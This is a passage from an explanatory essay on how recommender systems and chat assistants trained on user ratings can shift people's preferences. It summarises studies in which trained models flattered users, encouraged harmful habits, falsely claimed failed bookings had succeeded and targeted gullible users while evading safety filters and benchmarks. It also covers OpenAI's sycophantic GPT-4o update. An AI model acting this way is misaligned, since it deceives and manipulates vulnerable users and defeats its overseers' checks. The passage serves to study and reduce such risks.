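| Real-time reward: Hanna as she is each evening | **52** | 20 | 35 |
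| Final reward: Hanna as she is at the end | **60** | 10 | 25 |
| Initial reward: Hanna as she is today | −20 | **30** | 25 |
| Natural-shift reward: Hanna as she would have been that evening without the app | −20 | 20 | **35** |

Real-time reward rests on the idea that only the person living through a moment should judge it. Feeds that maximise clicks over a long horizon are also maximising this reward. It makes converting Hanna worthwhile for the same reason as with Bob and the conspiracy theories.

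Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can also describe welcome influence. Suppose the last column stood for choir practice, which Hanna dreads now but would love once she had been. Most people would then want a friend to push her into going. Because the ratings are the same in both cases, no rule based only on them can get both right.

Final reward is attractive because people often judge their past more wisely in hindsight. But it leaves out every objection Hanna had along the way. Even if the app were planning a single evening, gossip would score 6 and the Portuguese lesson 3, because one evening of gossip would make Hanna a fan before she rated it. Real-time reward would favor the lesson in that case. Similarly, an assistant trained on Alice's later satisfaction could learn to soothe her worries about her health instead of encouraging her to eat well, and she would end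 up content with fast food.

Under initial reward, a user's later tastes don't count, so the system seems to gain nothing by changing them. But in the example, it keeps showing Hanna Portuguese lessons after she has moved on to the piano. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They describe a therapy chatbot trained on the ratings of a user named Charlie, who at first endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage these patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again every few months might not help, because by then the chatbot may have led him to keep endorsing them.

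Initial reward can also lead a system to change people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life and rate every step of it −10. An assistant trained on his initial ratings would still push him into poetry and keep him there, because it counts only the ratings of his initial self. His dislike earns the assistant no reward, but the assistant can't give him what he first wanted without causing it.

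Someone could defend the assistant by saying that Derek wanted poetry even though he knew it might make him unhappy, so poetry was one of his ends and a loyal friend would have helped. That is a fair defence of the first push. But the objective would also reward continuing to push him after he has tried the life and rejected it, and the defence doesn't justify that.

Natural-shift reward works well for Hanna, since it changes as her interest moves from Portuguese to the piano. It doesn't help Derek, who would have gone on wanting to be a poet if left alone. It also doesn't reward a system for improving what someone wants. A tutor trained this way would get no credit for a pupil's pleasure in a subject the pupil would never have discovered alone.

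The other four objectives have weaknesses of their own:

| Objective | What the system does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained real-time reward | Maximises real-time reward, but only in ways that leave the person changing exactly as she would if the system did nothing | Rules out good influence as well as bad, and in most of the paper's examples permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Maximises the person's rating of the next step alone | Still rewards clickbait, limits what the system can do, and is hard to verify |
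| Privileged reward | Maximises the ratings of one chosen version of the person, such as one free of biases | Developers must choose the version, and pleasing it can still turn the person into someone else, as with Derek |
| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability | Considers only policies that every version of the person rates at least as highly as inaction, and discards any that another such policy beats | One dissenting version can rule out everything except inaction |

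### When every version has to agree

Unambiguous desirability is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal for allowing good influence without having to define it. A policy π, meaning a rule for what the system does in each situation, is unambiguously desirable if

EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(π₀; θ) for every state of mind θ that the person could reach

where EU(π; θ) is the total rating that the person in state θ would be expected to give to everything the system does under π, and π₀ is the policy of doing nothing.

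Suppose every version of Hanna rates an evening without the app at 0. Gossip throughout then fails, because Hanna today rates it at −20. Portuguese throughout passes, with 30 from Hanna today and 10 from each of the other two. Piano throughout also passes, with 20 from Hanna today, 10 from the gossip fan and 40 from the later Hanna. Neither Portuguese nor piano is better for all three, so the rule allows both and gives no way to choose between them.

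The rule also permits more influence than one might expect. A feed with five evenings of piano and five of gossip would get 0 from Hanna today, 35 from the fan and 10 from the later Hanna. It passes, although it would turn her into a fan she doesn't want to become. Discarding policies that another beats doesn't remove this feed, because no feed with less gossip would please the fan as much. The standard is low here because the rule compares feeds with having no app. A feed can be better than nothing for everyone and still be much worse for Hanna today than the lessons would be.

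In other cases, such as Bob's, the rule permits only inaction, because the original Bob objects to every conspiracy theory. The rule also gives a veto to versions of a person who may never exist. If the gossip fan rated Portuguese and piano at −1 instead of 1, a feed of only lessons would fail because she would give it −10, even though that feed would never turn Hanna into a gossip fan. The app would have to include at least two evenings of gossip or show Hanna nothing.

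Some disagreements between versions may be shallower than they look. The model treats anything that affects a rating as part of the state of mind, including moods, hunger and factual beliefs. Carroll and colleagues think it would be strange to say that someone's values have changed because she has just eaten breakfast or learned something new. But developers' methods for learning people's ratings don't separate these factors from preferences, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that they could do so completely.

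Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Where doing nothing is the only acceptable option, they suggest asking whether to build the system at all. They are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of whose wishes should count.

### A recommender penalised for shifting tastes

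A company has to predict how a recommender will change people before it can penalise the recommender for changing them. In the 2022 study, Carroll and colleagues showed how to attempt this using the slates people saw and the items they chose, which any feed records.

Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers assumed that an item's chance of being picked rises with its appeal to the user and with how common such items are in the slate. They then trained a neural network to estimate each user's next preferences from her history, adjusting it until its estimates, combined with this assumption, predicted the recorded choices.

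The trained network can simulate a recommender that no real user has tried. The network estimates the user's preferences, the new recommender picks a slate, and the program draws the user's choice according to the rule. The program then adds the slate and the choice to the user's history and repeats the cycle.

To measure how far a recommender moves someone, the researchers compare her with a version of herself whose tastes developed in a way they consider safe. The distance is the expected value of

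(x₁·u₁ − x₁·s₁) + (x₂·u₂ − x₂·s₂) + …

where x₁ is the first item she chooses, u₁ is her taste at that point, and s₁ is what her taste would have been on the safe path. As in Dean and Morgenstern's model, x₁·u₁ is her affinity for the item. The distance is large if she likes her choices much more than her safe self would.

In the earlier example, Hanna's affinity for the axe video was 0.80 before the first showing, then 0.89, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99 before the next four. If her initial taste is the safe one, the distance over five videos is 0.61. The measure covers only the items she chose, so if her interest in Portuguese had faded without her becoming fonder of axes, the distance would have been zero.

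The researchers used two safe paths, one where the user's tastes stay as they were at the start and one where they change as they would under a random feed. The penalised objective adds three equally weighted scores for how engaging the chosen items are to the user as she currently is, as she was at the start, and as she would be under the random feed.

They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. The table shows average totals over 1,000 runs.

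| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, long-horizon training produced the most engagement and the largest departure from what users had first liked. Users were highly engaged with items that, on average, they would initially have found worthless. With the penalty, long-horizon training did best by both safe standards, as expected, since the objective included both. The loss of engagement is more informative. It was 30 percent compared with the unpenalised long-horizon system, though Carroll and colleagues call it slight, and only about 8 percent compared with the ordinary myopic one.

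For these results, the researchers trained the recommenders on the simulated users themselves. A company would want to train on the learned model first, to avoid experimenting on people. When the researchers did so, the penalised system scored nearly as well on the simulated users, at 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43. However, the learned model overestimated the unpenalised long-horizon system's score by initial preferences, putting it at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08. A company relying on the model would have ranked the two long-horizon systems correctly but underestimated the harm done by the unpenalised one.

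The simulation made the task easier in several ways. A user's preferences were a single direction on a circle, and everyone started near the same point. Users drifted towards tastes they expected the feed to satisfy. The researchers made users choose less randomly in some parts of the circle, so that a long-horizon system would gain by moving people there. The recommender had only six kinds of slate. The researchers also knew the rule by which users chose, though their estimates held up fairly well when they tried a mistaken rule. They warn that real tastes depend on many beliefs about the world, and that a model might need far more data to capture this. What they call preferences are dispositions at a given moment, so the penalty would protect what Hanna picks tonight but perhaps not her ends.

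The random feed is a weak stand-in for having no recommender. In the simulation, it also moved people's tastes, in roughly the opposite direction from the unpenalised systems. A real random feed would draw on whatever creators upload, much of it made to suit the existing ranking, and Hanna would probably close it within minutes. Using a chronological feed, a rival app or an evening without her phone as the baseline would each produce a different estimate of how she would have changed naturally.

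A platform could check part of the method on real users without observing anyone's preferences. It could train the network on logs from before an experiment like the one on X, predict what people would choose after switching feeds, and compare the predictions with what they actually chose. Accurate predictions wouldn't prove that the estimated preferences were right, but poor predictions would be a good reason not to train a recommender on those estimates.

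### Removing the incentive to change people

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that part of the penalised recommender's objective rewards keeping people as they are. If a coworker got Hanna interested in the piano, the system could raise that part of its score by drawing her back to her original tastes. Farquhar and colleagues propose a system that gains nothing by changing her tastes or preserving them.

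They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what one wants for it and easy to harm it by deliberate action. People's political beliefs are an example. The designers draw a causal diagram like Kasirzadeh and Evans's and mark the user's interests as delicate. Training then ignores any reward a recommendation earns by changing those interests.

To do this, the designers choose a default action ā and estimate Z(ā), how her tastes would develop after it. Ordinary training scores an action a by U(a, Z(a)), the total reward when her tastes respond to what she sees. Training on a path-specific objective uses U(a, Z(ā)) instead. This score still includes all the action's other effects, but it is calculated with the tastes she would have had after the default.

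The paper illustrates this with a software agent that must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can push him into a river. Ordinary training teaches the agent to push him. The path-specific objective calculates the reward as if the person stays on the path whatever the agent does, so pushing him gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If he falls in by accident, it takes the short way. In the same way, a recommender could adapt if Hanna turns to the piano without having any reason to steer her there.

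Designers can set the default by simulating how a user's tastes would develop under a policy they trust, applying a rule for how such tastes usually develop, or freezing her tastes at their present state. Freezing them gives the recommender the initial reward, which scores its choices by the tastes she started with, so Derek's assistant would still push him into poetry.

Farquhar and colleagues tried all three in the news simulation that Krueger and colleagues had built. Each reduced the drift in users' tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15 percent to the training time. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but led to more of it by the end. Tastes still drifted under every method, and even a recommender that picked topics at random caused some drift, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw.

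Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate thing is also stable, meaning that it is unlikely to be harmed by actions not aimed at it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because they already withstand competing pressures, but also describe a user who happens to find radicalising content the most interesting. A recommender with no incentive to change her would still show it to her, and designers have no general way to prove in advance that this won't happen.

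The method also requires knowledge that designers of real feeds may lack. *Agent Incentives* (2021), which supplied the diagrams' formal rules, notes that designers must already know which variables affect which. They can learn some of this from how they built the system, but not how a video affects Hanna's interests. They also have to observe those interests at least partly. Even then, they cannot run an experiment in which she watches an episode of a serial with the tastes she would have had after watching something else. Beyond a single step, they have to rely on simulations or further assumptions.

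Finally, the designers have to decide what counts as delicate. In the news simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' tastes but not their loyalty to the platform, because they thought it fair for a recommender to earn loyalty by serving people well. In the earlier choice between a serial and a stand-alone sketch, this decision determines which one wins. If Hanna's habit of coming back for the serial is delicate, the extra evenings don't count, and the sketch wins by four minutes to three. If the designers regard the habit as loyalty the app has earned, the serial still wins.

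## What happens when chat assistants are trained on user approval

Alice's burger-ordering assistant and Charlie's therapy chatbot were thought experiments about AI systems that learn from their users' ratings. Companies now train real chat assistants partly on such ratings. If Hanna asks one whether she was wrong to snap at a colleague over a shift swap, she can rate the reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the company may use her rating to train later versions.

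### A rating in place of a click

A company can train a chat assistant using thumbs-up ratings as a reward, just as it can use clicks to train a feed. It can also reward the assistant for whatever brings Hanna back next week, as companies do when they train feeds for retention.

A ranker chooses among existing items, but an assistant writes its reply for Hanna, so training can affect every word. A thumbs-up is more deliberate than a click, and closer to a survey answer than to viewing time. But she usually gives it before she has spoken to her colleague, when she can judge only how the reply made her feel, and this limits how well it reflects what she wants.

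Developers have traditionally relied on paid raters instead. The raters compare replies, and developers train a "preference model" to predict which reply people will prefer, then use its predictions as the reward for the assistant. According to Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, companies are also interested in user ratings because these are free, fit the company's interest in keeping users satisfied, and could help an assistant adapt to each person.

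That last advantage also creates a risk. An assistant in training usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Hanna's messages reveal a lot about her, including what might win her approval in particular. Paid raters can be misled too. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing human evaluators of wrong answers.

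### Four kinds of simulated conversation

Williams and colleagues studied what an assistant would learn if its developer trained it on users' ratings alone. They simulated the users because repeatedly releasing such a model to real people would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They built four settings, with tens of thousands of opening situations.

| Setting | Simulated user | What the model learned |
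|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or violence | To encourage the habit and leave out its dangers |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, room or table, but can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on actions | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To play down the risks, so that more users tried it |
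| Political questions | Has strong views and asks about a political issue | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already undergone safety training. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as having received a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth a thumbs-down. They trained the assistant on these examples with KTO, a method that needs only replies marked good or bad, not pairs of replies to the same message. They then repeated the process with new conversations from the updated assistant.

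Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards says she is thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy more cards. The trained model calls her plan clever and advises her to watch the inventory so that nobody notices. Nobody had shown the model replies like this. Training could reinforce only replies the model produced itself, so it must have amplified small differences between replies that were mostly harmless at first. The researchers found similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, which had up to 27 billion parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion.

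In the therapy and political settings, each conversation had a single reply, so the training was myopic. It rewarded the model for telling users what they already wanted to hear, much as a feed is rewarded for serving the impulsive self. Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming". They avoid the word "tampering" because they think it suits deeper and more lasting influence, such as a change in preferences or values.

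The advice setting comes closer to an influence incentive. The assistant's first reply there affects whether the user takes the harmful step, and users who take it rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model could raise its score by changing what the user does. But the researchers wrote this link into the simulation and call it unrealistic. When they tried longer conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable and the models did not become much more harmful, so the study provides little evidence about long-horizon influence.

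### Two vulnerable users in a hundred

Most real people with a gambling problem would probably not reward an assistant for encouraging them to gamble, so Williams and colleagues divided the users in the therapy setting into two types. "Gameable" users, whose profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. The other users, whose profiles described them as independent, rewarded sound advice.

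Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the other 98 percent appropriate advice. Suppose, hypothetically, that encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by 3 points and lowers anyone else's by 3. Encouraging everybody would reduce the average rating by 2.88 points, but encouraging only the gameable users would raise it by 0.06. A company that watched average satisfaction would hardly notice that increase. But training works on individual conversations, and the encouraging reply scores much higher in conversations with gameable users.

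The original profiles told the model who was gullible, but it also learned to target users without that information. In a further test, half the users were gameable and the profiles differed only in whether people liked red or blue. The model learned to exploit the users who liked red, and did so faster than in the original test. When both types opened with identical messages, the model could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with other users. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender similarly used its first posts to find out which way a user leaned.

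Standard tests often miss such targeting. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy, which is excessive agreement or flattery. In the version with 2 percent gameable users, their scores didn't differ from the original's. The benchmark questions probably lacked the cues that triggered the harmful replies.

All these results depend on simulated users who consistently rewarded bad advice. A real person in trouble might reward it one day and resent it the next, or never rate it. Williams and colleagues argue that the concern holds as long as a small minority of real users give such feedback. That seems plausible, but the simulation can't show how large that minority is, or whether a company's other training signals would outweigh these users' ratings.

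### Remedies that hid the behaviour

The researchers mixed examples from existing safety datasets into the training data. Even when the examples made up 75 percent of the data, they reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. The examples did improve the benchmark scores, so a developer could have concluded that the model was safe when it was still encouraging vulnerable users.

The researchers also had a second language model read each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. They tested four versions of this filter. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best. In the therapy and political settings, filtering removed most of the harmful examples, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

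In the booking setting, the assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded once the filter was in place, but it learned to discourage people from booking at all. For instance, it asked a traveller whether she really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The researchers had explicitly instructed the filter to detect attempts to hide errors from the user, but the new tactic was harder to recognise as deception.

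The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, but this did not help much, because the model almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user. It had not written out reasoning during training, so training on ratings seems to have distorted its explanations as well as its replies.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A similar problem appeared in a real product, ChatGPT, in 2025. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's models, on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also fed their anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse.

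OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Giving approval more weight can rank a flattering reply above a frank one even if every signal is as accurate as before, just as changing the weights in a feed's scoring formula can reorder the feed.

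User approval also influenced the decision to launch. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the users' response. Krueger and colleagues had warned about this kind of selection. Even if the ratings had played no part in training, choosing between finished models by how much users liked them would have favored the flattering one.

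OpenAI's account is good evidence that a system can score well on user approval while serving its users badly, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and brought in newer data, and OpenAI said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It published no measurements of how users' beliefs or wishes changed during those few days.

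### Whether people prefer an assistant that agrees

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often assistants agree with users and how that agreement affects users. They first tested 11 models, which affirmed what users had done 49 percent more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where members judge who is at fault in an argument. When the forum had blamed the person asking, the models' responses supported that person 51 percent of the time.

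The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in someone else's dispute and read one reply to it. In the third, they spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant. The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive replies that either took their side or didn't. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

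| Experiment | Participants | Effect of agreement on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 points (62%) | −1.34 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 points (43%) | −1.04 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | +1.03 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

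Neither a friendlier style nor the knowledge that a reply came from an AI made a significant difference to these effects.

People also preferred the assistant that agreed with them. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the live chats they rated its replies 9 percent higher for quality and said they were 13 percent more likely to use it again for similar questions (a difference of 0.61 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.33 to 0.88). They also trusted it more. Participants called the agreeing assistant fair or objective about as often as the disagreeing one, so many of them may have mistaken its agreement for an independent opinion.

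The comparison probably overstates the effect of agreement. In the live chats, the researchers instructed one assistant to treat the user's actions as reasonable and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference between the groups therefore combines the effects of agreement and condemnation. Some participants may have been in the right, and they would have had good reason to rate the condemning assistant poorly. A third assistant that asked questions and gave no verdict would have shown how much agreement alone contributes.

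Cheng and colleagues recorded whether people said they would come back, but not whether they did. The higher ratings show a preference for agreement, but participants may well have had that preference before the experiment, so the ratings don't show that talking to the assistant made anyone want more agreement.

The drop in willingness to apologise is different, because it is a change in what people were disposed to do, and random assignment shows that the replies caused it. It counts as a preference shift, although the researchers measured it immediately after the conversation and it may not have lasted. The shift need not involve a change in ends. If Hanna decides that her colleague was to blame, she may still want to get on with the colleague just as much, but believe that she has nothing to apologise for.

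### How users rate conversations that weaken their judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar effects in ordinary use. The team, led by researchers at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the team used language models to classify and summarise the conversations.

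The researchers looked for the risk that an assistant might confirm a user's false beliefs, make moral judgements that the user should make for herself, or take over decisions and actions that depend on her values. They classified conversations by their potential for these harms because a transcript seldom reveals what the user values or what she did next.

Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent). Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development. Users generally asked for this kind of help. They asked whether a partner was manipulating them or what exact words to send, and often accepted the answer without questioning it.

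Some conversations showed signs that the harm had already happened. In about one in 2,100 conversations, a user adopted a distorted belief, for example by acting on a conspiracy theory that the assistant had confirmed. In about one in 5,600, a user had acted against their own values. Some people sent a partner or relative messages the assistant had drafted, then regretted it and said the words had not been theirs. The true rates may be higher, since few people return to the same conversation to report a regret.

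Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 user-rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 to see how users felt about such conversations. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had adopted a false belief. But the share was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or accepted a moral judgement that wasn't their own.

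This suggests that ratings can reveal harm when users notice it before they rate. A user who regrets sending a message knows that something went wrong, but one who has come to believe in a plot against him may be grateful for the assistant's help in uncovering it. His thumbs-up then reflects judgment that the conversation itself helped to shape, a weakness shared by objectives based on final reward.

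The ratings show only an association, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that returned the decision to them. People who hand over decisions may be more grateful for any help, and those who choose to rate a conversation may differ from those who don't. Still, the pattern held across subjects, so it doesn't arise merely because people rate personal conversations more generously than technical ones.

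The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm also grew during the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, though it stayed below 10 percent. People may have become more willing to defer to the assistant as they got used to it, which would be a preference shift. But the increase roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, and the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. For example, as models improved, fewer users may have rated a conversation just to complain about a basic failure. The researchers could not separate these explanations because they did not follow individual users over time.

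Users' regret over the messages is evidence that their ends had not changed in those cases. Users who said the words had not been theirs were judging them by values they still held.

### What developers have proposed instead

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised in May 2025 to add tests for sycophancy to its pre-launch checks, hold back any model with behaviour problems even if trial users liked it, and give more weight to its expert testers' opinions. Cheng and colleagues' 11 models included GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, but an average over all of them can't show whether the new checks worked.

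In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help in a case like Hanna's, if she follows flattering advice and regrets it a week later. It would help less with a user who still believes a conspiracy theory and is satisfied with the assistant that confirmed it. As with feeds, training for satisfaction over a longer period could also reward an assistant for making people dependent on it.

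Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model that developers had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies would discourage the harmful replies that users tend to rate highly. They used 360 invented conversations designed to tempt an assistant into taking over the user's judgement. For each conversation, they generated up to 32 replies with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and picked the reply the preference model scored highest. Picking from a larger number would have made replies that took over more common if the preference model favored them, and rarer if it disfavored them. Their share hardly changed, so the preference model was safer than users' raw ratings would suggest, but it did little to protect users' judgement.

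The researchers propose training preference models to value users' judgement explicitly. This would require a reliable way to recognise when a reply respects that judgement. The language model they used to do this sometimes treated two replies with identical advice differently because one added a phrase like "but you know best". An assistant trained to score well with such a grader could learn to add the phrase while still making the decision for the user.

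## What the feed evidence predicts for assistants that propose plans

Most of the conversations in these studies ended with a piece of advice. A planning assistant proposes whole courses of action, as in Drexler's scheme for keeping people in charge. Hanna might ask one how to get closer to her husband's family over the next year. It would draft some plans, show her two or three, and build on whichever she approved. The parts of this process correspond to the parts of a feed:

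| In a feed | In a planning assistant |
|---|---|
| Stock of items | All the plans the model could draft |
| Item | Plan |
| Slate | Shortlist |
| Click | Approval of a plan |
| Engagement | Approval rate |
| Return visits and advertising revenue | Subscription renewals and commission on purchases |

Feeds and planning assistants differ most in the stock of options they draw on. The videos that Hanna's feed leaves out still exist, and she could search for them. If her assistant never drafts a particular plan, she can learn of it only by thinking of it herself or asking someone else.

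Drexler suggests a step that resembles candidate generation, in which models of what people approve and disapprove of would help a design system drop options with predictable, excessive side effects before anyone looks at them. This would be useful if the models predicted what people would approve of after careful thought. If developers trained the models on quick approvals, the system might also drop options that sound like hard work.

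### A shortlist that wins approvals and misses the goal

Hanna's mother-in-law speaks only Portuguese, and Hanna tells the assistant that she wants to be able to talk with her in a year. The assistant has three plans but can show only two on the screen. The numbers are invented.

| Plan | Appeal to Hanna | Chance of reaching her goal if she picks it |
|---|---|---|
| Language app, ten minutes a day | 6 | 5% |
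| Weekly evening class | 3 | 20% |
| Weekly video call with her mother-in-law | 1 | 60% |

Assume her chance of picking a plan is its appeal divided by the total appeal of everything on offer, and that rejecting the whole shortlist counts as an option with an appeal of 1. Offered the app and the class, she picks the app 60 percent of the time and the class 30 percent. Her chance of reaching her goal is then 0.6 × 5 percent + 0.3 × 20 percent, or 9 percent.

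| Shortlist | Chance that she approves a plan | Chance that she reaches her goal |
|---|---|---|
| App and class | 90% | 9% |
| App and calls | 88% | 11% |
| Class and calls | 80% | 24% |

The shortlist that wins the most approvals serves her goal worst. This is a case of selective service, because nobody has misdescribed a plan or changed her tastes.

Drexler's Pareto criteria wouldn't prevent it. The app is the easiest plan, the calls are the most effective, and the class falls between them on both counts, so the criteria rule out none of the three and don't determine which two she is shown. Scoring each plan by how well it would work if she accepted it would select the class and the calls, but someone would have to check a year later whether she could talk to her mother-in-law.

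A commission would change the shortlist again. If the app's maker paid for each new customer and nobody paid for the other plans, the company would earn most from a shortlist of the app and the calls. Hanna would then pick the app 75 percent of the time, because the shortlist would leave out the class, the app's closest competitor.

A plan's low appeal can also be a good reason to leave it out. Hanna may dread the calls because she and her mother-in-law quarrel, and an assistant that ignored this would put one stated goal ahead of everything else she cares about.

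### Drift towards plans that are easy to approve

Ranking by engagement favors whatever gets a quick response, and training on approvals should likewise favor plans that users approve quickly. Suppose a model starts out drafting easy and demanding plans equally often. Users approve 80 percent of the easy ones and 40 percent of the demanding ones, and the company trains each new version to imitate the approved plans. Easy plans then make up two thirds of the drafts after one round of training, four fifths after two and eight ninths after three.

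This drift requires that people approve plans before seeing the results, that the easier plans are not also the more effective ones, and that the company gives approvals more weight than results. If most people reported honestly on their progress after three months, and the company trained the assistant on those reports, the drift could stop or reverse.

To test the prediction, researchers could give two groups of users assistants that start from the same model and differ only in their objective. They would retrain one every month on approvals and the other on progress towards the goal each user wrote down at the start. Coaches who didn't know which assistant had written a plan would judge how demanding it was and how likely it was to work. If the two assistants' plans stayed equally demanding and promising after several rounds, the prediction would be wrong. Researchers could also occasionally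 show users ten plans instead of two, to see whether they pick one that the shortlist would have left out.

### Accepted plans that narrow later ones

Once Hanna has picked the app, the assistant has a record of her choosing a cheap plan she can follow alone. If it treats that choice as evidence of her taste, next month's shortlist may consist of more apps. But she never turned down the calls, because the assistant didn't offer them, just as her feed didn't show her the Portuguese course.

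When an assistant proposes plans, the narrowing could extend to the user's goal itself. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026) distinguishes the goal a person first describes from the one she endorses after a long exchange of proposals and revisions. It theorizes that people who start with similar goals may end up with different ones because they saw different proposals in a different order. The paper proposes ways to study this effect but does not measure its size.

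Studies of writing offer some support. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), an AI system's suggestions drew people's attention and anchored their ideas, which affected what felt natural to write next. The paper does not claim to show cause and effect, but it cites earlier work in which autocomplete changed both what people wrote and the attitudes they later reported.

Planning involves some narrowing of options. If Hanna has paid for a class, she needs help with her homework rather than a new list of classes. The prediction concerns options she would still choose if she saw them. It applies if the assistant remembers her choices or learns from them, rarely offers anything unlike them, and rarely asks her to restate her goal.

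Researchers could randomise which plan people see first, let them work with the assistant for two months, and then offer everyone the same ten plans. If people who started with the app chose no differently from those who started with the class, the early choice would not have changed what they wanted. The researchers would also erase the assistant's memory for a random half of each group before its next shortlist. If people with the same goal got equally varied shortlists with and without the memory, the assistant would not have narrowed its proposals in response to their choices.

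### Training that rewards easier goals

An objective that covers many sessions can reward the assistant for changing Hanna's goal. Suppose it asks her after each weekly session whether the session helped with her goal, and training maximises her total number of yeses. Her goal is to hold a conversation, which is slow to learn, so she says yes 40 percent of the time. If her goal were to memorise 500 words, she would say yes 90 percent of the time. Talking her into the smaller goal takes five sessions, during which she says yes only 10 percent of the time.

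Over eight sessions, the assistant gets 3.2 yeses on average whether it leaves her goal alone or lowers it. Over 50 sessions, it gets 20 if it leaves her goal alone and 41 if it lowers it. This advantage depends on scoring each session by the goal she has at the time. Scoring by her original goal would remove the advantage but risk the lock-in described earlier. The assistant must also discover a way to change her goal during training, which may be hard, given the trouble Williams and colleagues had with long conversations.

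A good tutor also sometimes lowers a pupil's goal because it was unrealistic. People's higher-level goals can also change significantly over months as their circumstances do, according to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), which notes that most ways of training and evaluating language models assume fixed preferences. A study of how assistants affect users' goals would therefore need a group without an assistant, and would have to give all groups the same facts about how hard each goal is.

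The other groups would use assistants that differed only in their objective. One would maximise the rating of each session separately, another would maximise the total over six months, and a third would maximise the same total, with progress measured against the goal people declared at the start. All participants would write down their goals, and what they would give up for them, before the study, every month during it, and three months after it ended. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) argues that people are probably unaware of gradual changes in their thinking over repeated use of AI, so asking them later whether their goals had changed would be unreliable.

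The prediction would fail for that assistant if goals became no easier with the six-month objective than with the single-session one. If goals did become easier, but by just as much in the group scored by original goals, the change would be a side effect rather than something the assistant learned from being rewarded for easier goals.

### Commitments that outlast the assistant

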